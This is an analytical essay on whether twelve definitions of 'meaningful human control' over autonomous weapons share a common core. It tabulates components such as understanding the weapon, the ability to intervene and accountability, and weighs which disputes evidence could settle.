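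## Do the definitions share a common core?

Most of the twelve definitions from Article 36's to Kwik's are more specific than the governments' phrase "control and human judgement". They set out what a person must know, decide or be able to do, so it is possible to count how many require the same things.

### Six components

In the table, "yes" means a definition requires the component in every use of a weapon, or by default. "Partly" means the component is optional, implied, required only in some circumstances, or described as a purpose or result of control. "No" means a weapon can meet the definition without the component.

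| Definition | Understanding the weapon | Knowing the context | Limits on area and time | Decision for each attack | Ability to intervene | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| ICRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
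| Bode and Watts | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Military lawyers' test | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| US directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Sharkey | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
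| Kwik | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Number of "yes"** | **8** | **9** | **4** | **6** | **3** | **2** |

All twelve definitions include, at least in part, a requirement that people understand the weapon and know its surroundings. They differ much more on whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon after launch.

Several entries are debatable. The Campaign gets "partly" throughout because it has not said which components a treaty should make compulsory. The military lawyers get "yes" for context because IHL expressly requires attackers to verify their targets. They get only "partly" for a decision about each attack because lawyers dispute whether IHL requires a person to make one. Horowitz and Scharre want an informed decision to use the weapon but leave open how many attacks that decision may cover. Amoroso and Tamburrini get "yes" because their strict default would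 apply until states agreed on exceptions. The US directive gets "yes" for area and time, even though it sets no maximum, because a weapon must stay within the limits its commander intended.

These choices matter most for the elements with the least agreement. If every "partly" counted as a "yes", the number of definitions that include the ability to intervene would rise from three to eight, and the number that include accountability would rise from two to eight. With either way of counting, many more definitions include understanding the weapon and knowing the context.

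### Earlier comparisons

Kwik's framework grew out of a comparison in Musco Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), a law degree project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Musco Eklund chose nine participants in the debate to cover the positions that existing law is enough, that some regulation is needed, and that states should ban these weapons. Four were civil society organisations: the ICRC, iPRAW, Article 36 and the Campaign. The others were the United States, Russia, Sweden, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

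Musco Eklund read what each had published up to November 2019 and noted everything it said about how people should control autonomy in weapons. She grouped the recurring demands into seven "key elements". Five of them resemble columns in the table above: controlling the context, understanding the weapon, understanding the environment, supervision with the ability to intervene, and accountability. The other two are ethical considerations and predictability with reliability.

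She compared the four most detailed definitions, from the ICRC, iPRAW, Article 36 and the United States, in a table. All four addressed understanding the weapon, understanding the environment, predictability and supervision. Only two of the four had an entry for each of the remaining elements. She warned that an empty cell did not prove that an organisation had never mentioned the subject.

Some of her results differ from the count above. She credits the US directive with supervision and intervention because operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive gets "no" in the count above because it doesn't require anyone to be able to stop a weapon after launch. She also left the ICRC's box for accountability empty, while *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists accountability among the ICRC's requirements. Careful readers can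 evidently classify the same organisation differently, depending partly on which of its papers they use.

Musco Eklund concluded that the concept was not yet defined well enough to base any regulation on, but that the elements were a useful starting point. She also noted that most of them came from debates about IHL, which applies only in armed conflict. The right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights would add requirements, including national rules on the use of force and a test of whether force was absolutely necessary. An army occupying a town may have to determine which body of law applies before it knows what control it needs.

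Kwik was more optimistic and argued that the accounts form a coherent picture once they are abstract enough. But Kwik deliberately looked for what the sources had in common and generally kept an element if nobody had objected to it, and an author who omits a requirement has not necessarily accepted it. The sources are hard to sort even on the live link, where they openly conflict, and Kwik cites the same 2017 article by the military lawyer Alan Schuller on both sides.

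Newer work has not settled whether the definitions share a common core. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command, reproduces a list by the legal scholars Boutin and Woodcock. The list includes understanding the system and its interaction with its environment, defining the mission's targets and restrictions, and leaving room for human judgement about the law. It does not include a means of stopping the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) draws on Ekelhof and Musco Eklund, yet it defines meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator has "direct oversight and intervention over a system's actions". This definition makes intervention central, although only three of the twelve definitions clearly require it.

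NATO's science organisation released a report on meaningful human control in January 2026 (GovConExec, *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, 2026). Its research group found broad agreement that such control is necessary but differing views on what it involves (Nordic Defence Sector, *NATO report on human control in military AI*). The group listed 17 methods for achieving control, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness, and said there was no universal solution. Maathuis and Cools's systematic literature review covers the risks of autonomous weapons and the measures against them, but not definitions of control.

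### The case for convergence

Parties with opposed politics want some of the same things. Article 36 and the United States disagree about a treaty, but both want users to understand what a weapon does and where it can fail. Russia told the GGE in 2019 that states should decide the details of human control for themselves, but it mentioned the possibility of human intervention as one element.

The definitions overlap because they share an aim, predictability, which Musco Eklund described as a "goal-element" that the other elements help to achieve. People can predict a weapon's effects better if they understand it, know the surroundings and limit where it operates. Campaigners want predictability to protect civilians, and commanders want it because an unpredictable weapon may miss the enemy or kill their own troops. Since each group has its own reason to want predictability, their agreement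 is more likely to last than if they agreed only on a slogan.

Some disputes also disappear once it is clear what people are supposed to control. Musco Eklund gives the example of an artillery projectile that releases two submunitions over a chosen area. Each detonates if its sensors find an object that matches its target profile, and otherwise destroys itself. She writes that there is no human control after launch, but that people exercise meaningful human control beforehand, when they choose the area and the target profile, check the weather and calculate the trajectory. These statements are compatible because nobody controls the weapon after launch, but the gunners control the attack, and also its effects if they know what is in the area.

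The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says that meaningful human control has never been an argument for direct physical control over weapons. It places control before, during and after war, in processes and rules that people create. This description fits most of the twelve definitions, but "never" is too strong, because the Non-Aligned Movement has asked for direct human control and supervision "at all times".

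Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes an imagined strike that shows how focusing on the wrong object of control can mislead people. A drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission to attack. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful human control, though the operator plainly did not control the strike. It is more useful to ask who let the drone fire without an answer, and what they knew at the time.

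### The case for lasting disagreement

Definitions that would both get a tick for "intervention" in a table may still require different things. iPRAW wanted the operator to be able to override the system at any time, whereas Article 36 asked for the potential for timely intervention. Sweden objected to demands for control at all times because they would rule out existing weapons that nobody can call back and few people oppose. The submunitions would fail iPRAW's requirement but could satisfy Sweden.

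"Understanding" has a similar problem. The gunners could know from trials which vehicles set off the submunitions without knowing how the sensors reach their result. iPRAW also required the design to let operators understand why the system produced a particular outcome, though it did not expect them to understand the software itself.

Musco Eklund thought one of the biggest differences was over whether a machine may select and engage targets at all. In the American view, the person who activates the weapon has made the decision to use force, and the weapon carries it out. The Campaign argued that a machine which determines whom to target is making a decision that people should make. Specifying the object of control doesn't resolve this, because both sides can agree on what the software does, who launched it and what that person knew, and still disagree about whether the arrangement is acceptable.

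Not all governments accept that control is the right subject. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) found growing support for the standard in states' submissions to the UN Secretary-General, but noted that the United States objects to a focus on "control". The United States thinks this focus obscures the real question of whether people comply with the law.

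### Many meanings and several purposes

The philosopher Scott Robbins distinguished three ways to read "meaningful" in the phrase. It might describe the human, so that only someone with suitable abilities or qualifications may be in charge. It might describe the control, which would exclude an operator who can press a button but lacks time or information. Or it might refer to meaningful things, such as judgements of good and bad, that people should not hand over to machines at all.

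"Human" is ambiguous too. The controller could be a designer, an operator, someone affected by the system, or a government that decides where it may be used. Robbins also considers a reading on which a machine could exercise *human-like* control by responding to human reasons, and finds it in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. The thing controlled could be the system's training data, its inputs, its outputs, or the contexts in which it operates.

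Under these readings, different people have a role in controlling a drone like the Hornet. Engineers choose the training pictures, a government decides whether to allow the drone near towns, and an operator accepts or rejects a target. A civilian driver on the road is affected most but has almost no influence. Robbins wants people to specify which kind of control they mean, and does not try to find the true meaning of "meaningful human control".

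This is good advice, but it shows less disagreement about weapons than it may seem to. Robbins recognises that writers on weapons mostly mean an operator's control over what a system does, and calls this narrow. Several of the twelve definitions are already broader and include engineers and commanders. The reading of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is also incomplete, because their tracing condition requires an actual person who understands the system and answers for it.

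Jovana Davidovic, also a philosopher, raises a more serious difficulty. Davidovic argues that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what it is for, and identifies five purposes:

- safety and precision;
- responsibility and accountability;
- morality and dignity;
- democratic engagement and consent;
- the stability of institutions, for which the mere appearance of control may sometimes be enough.

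The purpose of human control affects where the person should be. For safety, an armed force should put people wherever tests show that they reduce mistakes, even if that is only at deployment. For responsibility, it has more freedom in where to put them, provided it is clear who is responsible. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a person to take the last step before someone dies. The purpose also affects what people need to know. Someone who is there for safety may only need to know when not to trust the system, but someone who will be held responsible needs enough explanation to form a justified belief.

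Suppose tests show that a drone searching for army trucks mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a target, while an operator looking at the same pictures mistakes 2 in 100. The drone should choose the targets if only safety matters, but the operator should choose them if dignity matters most, despite making twice as many mistakes. A commander who has studied the test results could answer for the attack in either case, so responsibility isn't a reason to prefer one over the other.

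The force might avoid the conflict by requiring the drone and the operator to agree. A civilian vehicle would then be in danger only if both made the same mistake, which would happen at most once in 100 vehicles, or once in 5,000 if their mistakes were independent. They probably would not be, because an operator may defer to the machine and the same mud or fog may mislead both. Still, the force could satisfy both purposes if it had time to ask the operator and accepted missing more real targets. A ship's crew under attack from piloted aircraft may not have that time. The crew could be killed while waiting for a person to decide about each pilot, so the captain would have to choose between the two purposes.

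The twelve definitions differ in purpose in this way. Horowitz and Scharre's third component deals mainly with safety, and tracing deals with responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to serve as a fail-safe, an accountable agent and a moral agent at once, so it isn't surprising that their definition is among the strictest.

### Which disputes could evidence settle?

People can settle a disagreement about wording by explaining what they mean, but even extensive explanation and evidence may not settle one about values. The main disputes divide roughly as follows.

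| Dispute | Kind | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is accountability part of control or a result of it? | Wording | Saying which is meant |
| Does "control" mean control over the weapon or over its effects? | Mostly wording | Naming the object of control |
| Should rules concentrate on the operator or on limits to the weapon? | Emphasis, and partly fact | Comparing how often each prevents mistakes |
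| Can a supervisor notice and stop a rare mistake in time? | Fact | Long trials with realistic equipment |
| Can a drone tell army trucks from civilian ones on a busy road? | Fact | Tests in varied conditions |
| How much risk to civilians is acceptable? | Value | Political and moral argument |
| May a machine select a person to kill if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers? | Value | Political and moral argument |

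Legal disputes do not fit neatly into any of these kinds. Whether a three-hour search counts as one attack depends partly on what "attack" means in Additional Protocol I, but governments also argue about it for reasons of value and interest, because they know the answer would allow or forbid certain weapons. States could settle the question by agreement, and a court could settle it for the parties to a case, but experiments could not.

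Disputes about wording can also hide larger disagreements. The 2026 dispute over where to put the word "human", for example, was partly about whether a careful commander must also be able to act after launch.

Evidence could settle the factual disputes, and some of it would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could give crews a system that is nearly always right, let them work with it for months, and record how many of its rare mistakes they stop. They could also run the same weapon with a smaller search area and no supervisor, and compare the harm with the harm under supervision.

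The results would not make everyone adopt the same definition. If supervisors missed most mistakes, Boulanin and colleagues would probably want narrower targets and tighter limits to compensate. Bode and Watts would conclude that states should not develop weapons that no crew can supervise properly. Horowitz and Scharre might not change their definition, because it already relies on the decision to use the weapon. Each could accept the same finding, and governments would still have to choose among their recommendations.

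Campaigners often combine objections that better technology could resolve with moral objections that it could not, so it is hard to tell how much their opposition would fall if the technology improved.

### Is the core too thin?

A core drawn from the best-supported components would require a deliberate decision to use a weapon, made beforehand by people who understand the weapon and know the surroundings well enough to foresee its likely effects. Only Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition could clearly be met without such a decision. This core would be sufficient under few of the other definitions, but it could serve as a minimum under all of them, perhaps after some argument about which people it refers to.

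Critics can object that such a core doesn't settle hard cases, because people can disagree about what counts as "well enough". A commander who sends a drone to search 50 square kilometres for three hours can claim to know the area's usual traffic. An opponent who accepts the same core can reply that knowing the usual traffic is not the same as knowing about the next bus. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a similar complaint that the word "meaningful" is too vague for practical use, and proposed "mindful" to stress deliberate, conscious judgement. "Mindful" describes the state of mind a commander should be in, but it doesn't specify how much the commander must know about the road.

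A more specific core would have fewer supporters. Six definitions clearly require a decision about each attack, but only Sharkey's and Amoroso and Tamburrini's clearly require both that and the ability to intervene. Neither of these two currently accepts a ship's gun in automatic mode, so governments that own such guns would probably reject a core that included both requirements.

The core still rules out some practices. An army could not send a weapon into a town that nobody had studied, or use one whose behaviour nobody had tested. It could not rely on an operator who approves targets in twenty seconds with no information, unless somebody else had examined those targets. The Patriot crews of 2003 would not have met the standard either, because the Army had not told them how unreliable their software was.

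Military lawyers may answer that the duty to take precautions already forbids most of this, and they are largely right about the attack itself. But the core also covers what people need beforehand, which can be checked while there is still time to fix problems. These checks don't require deciding how many civilian vehicles are too many. For example, a weapon reviewer can ask whether the test results have reached the crews, and an inspector can ask a commander what would trigger the weapon besides the intended target.

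The shared core is a weaker basis for a treaty than the agreement among authors suggests. The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects came close to stating that core as a prohibition, but in 2026 governments could not agree to keep the ban.
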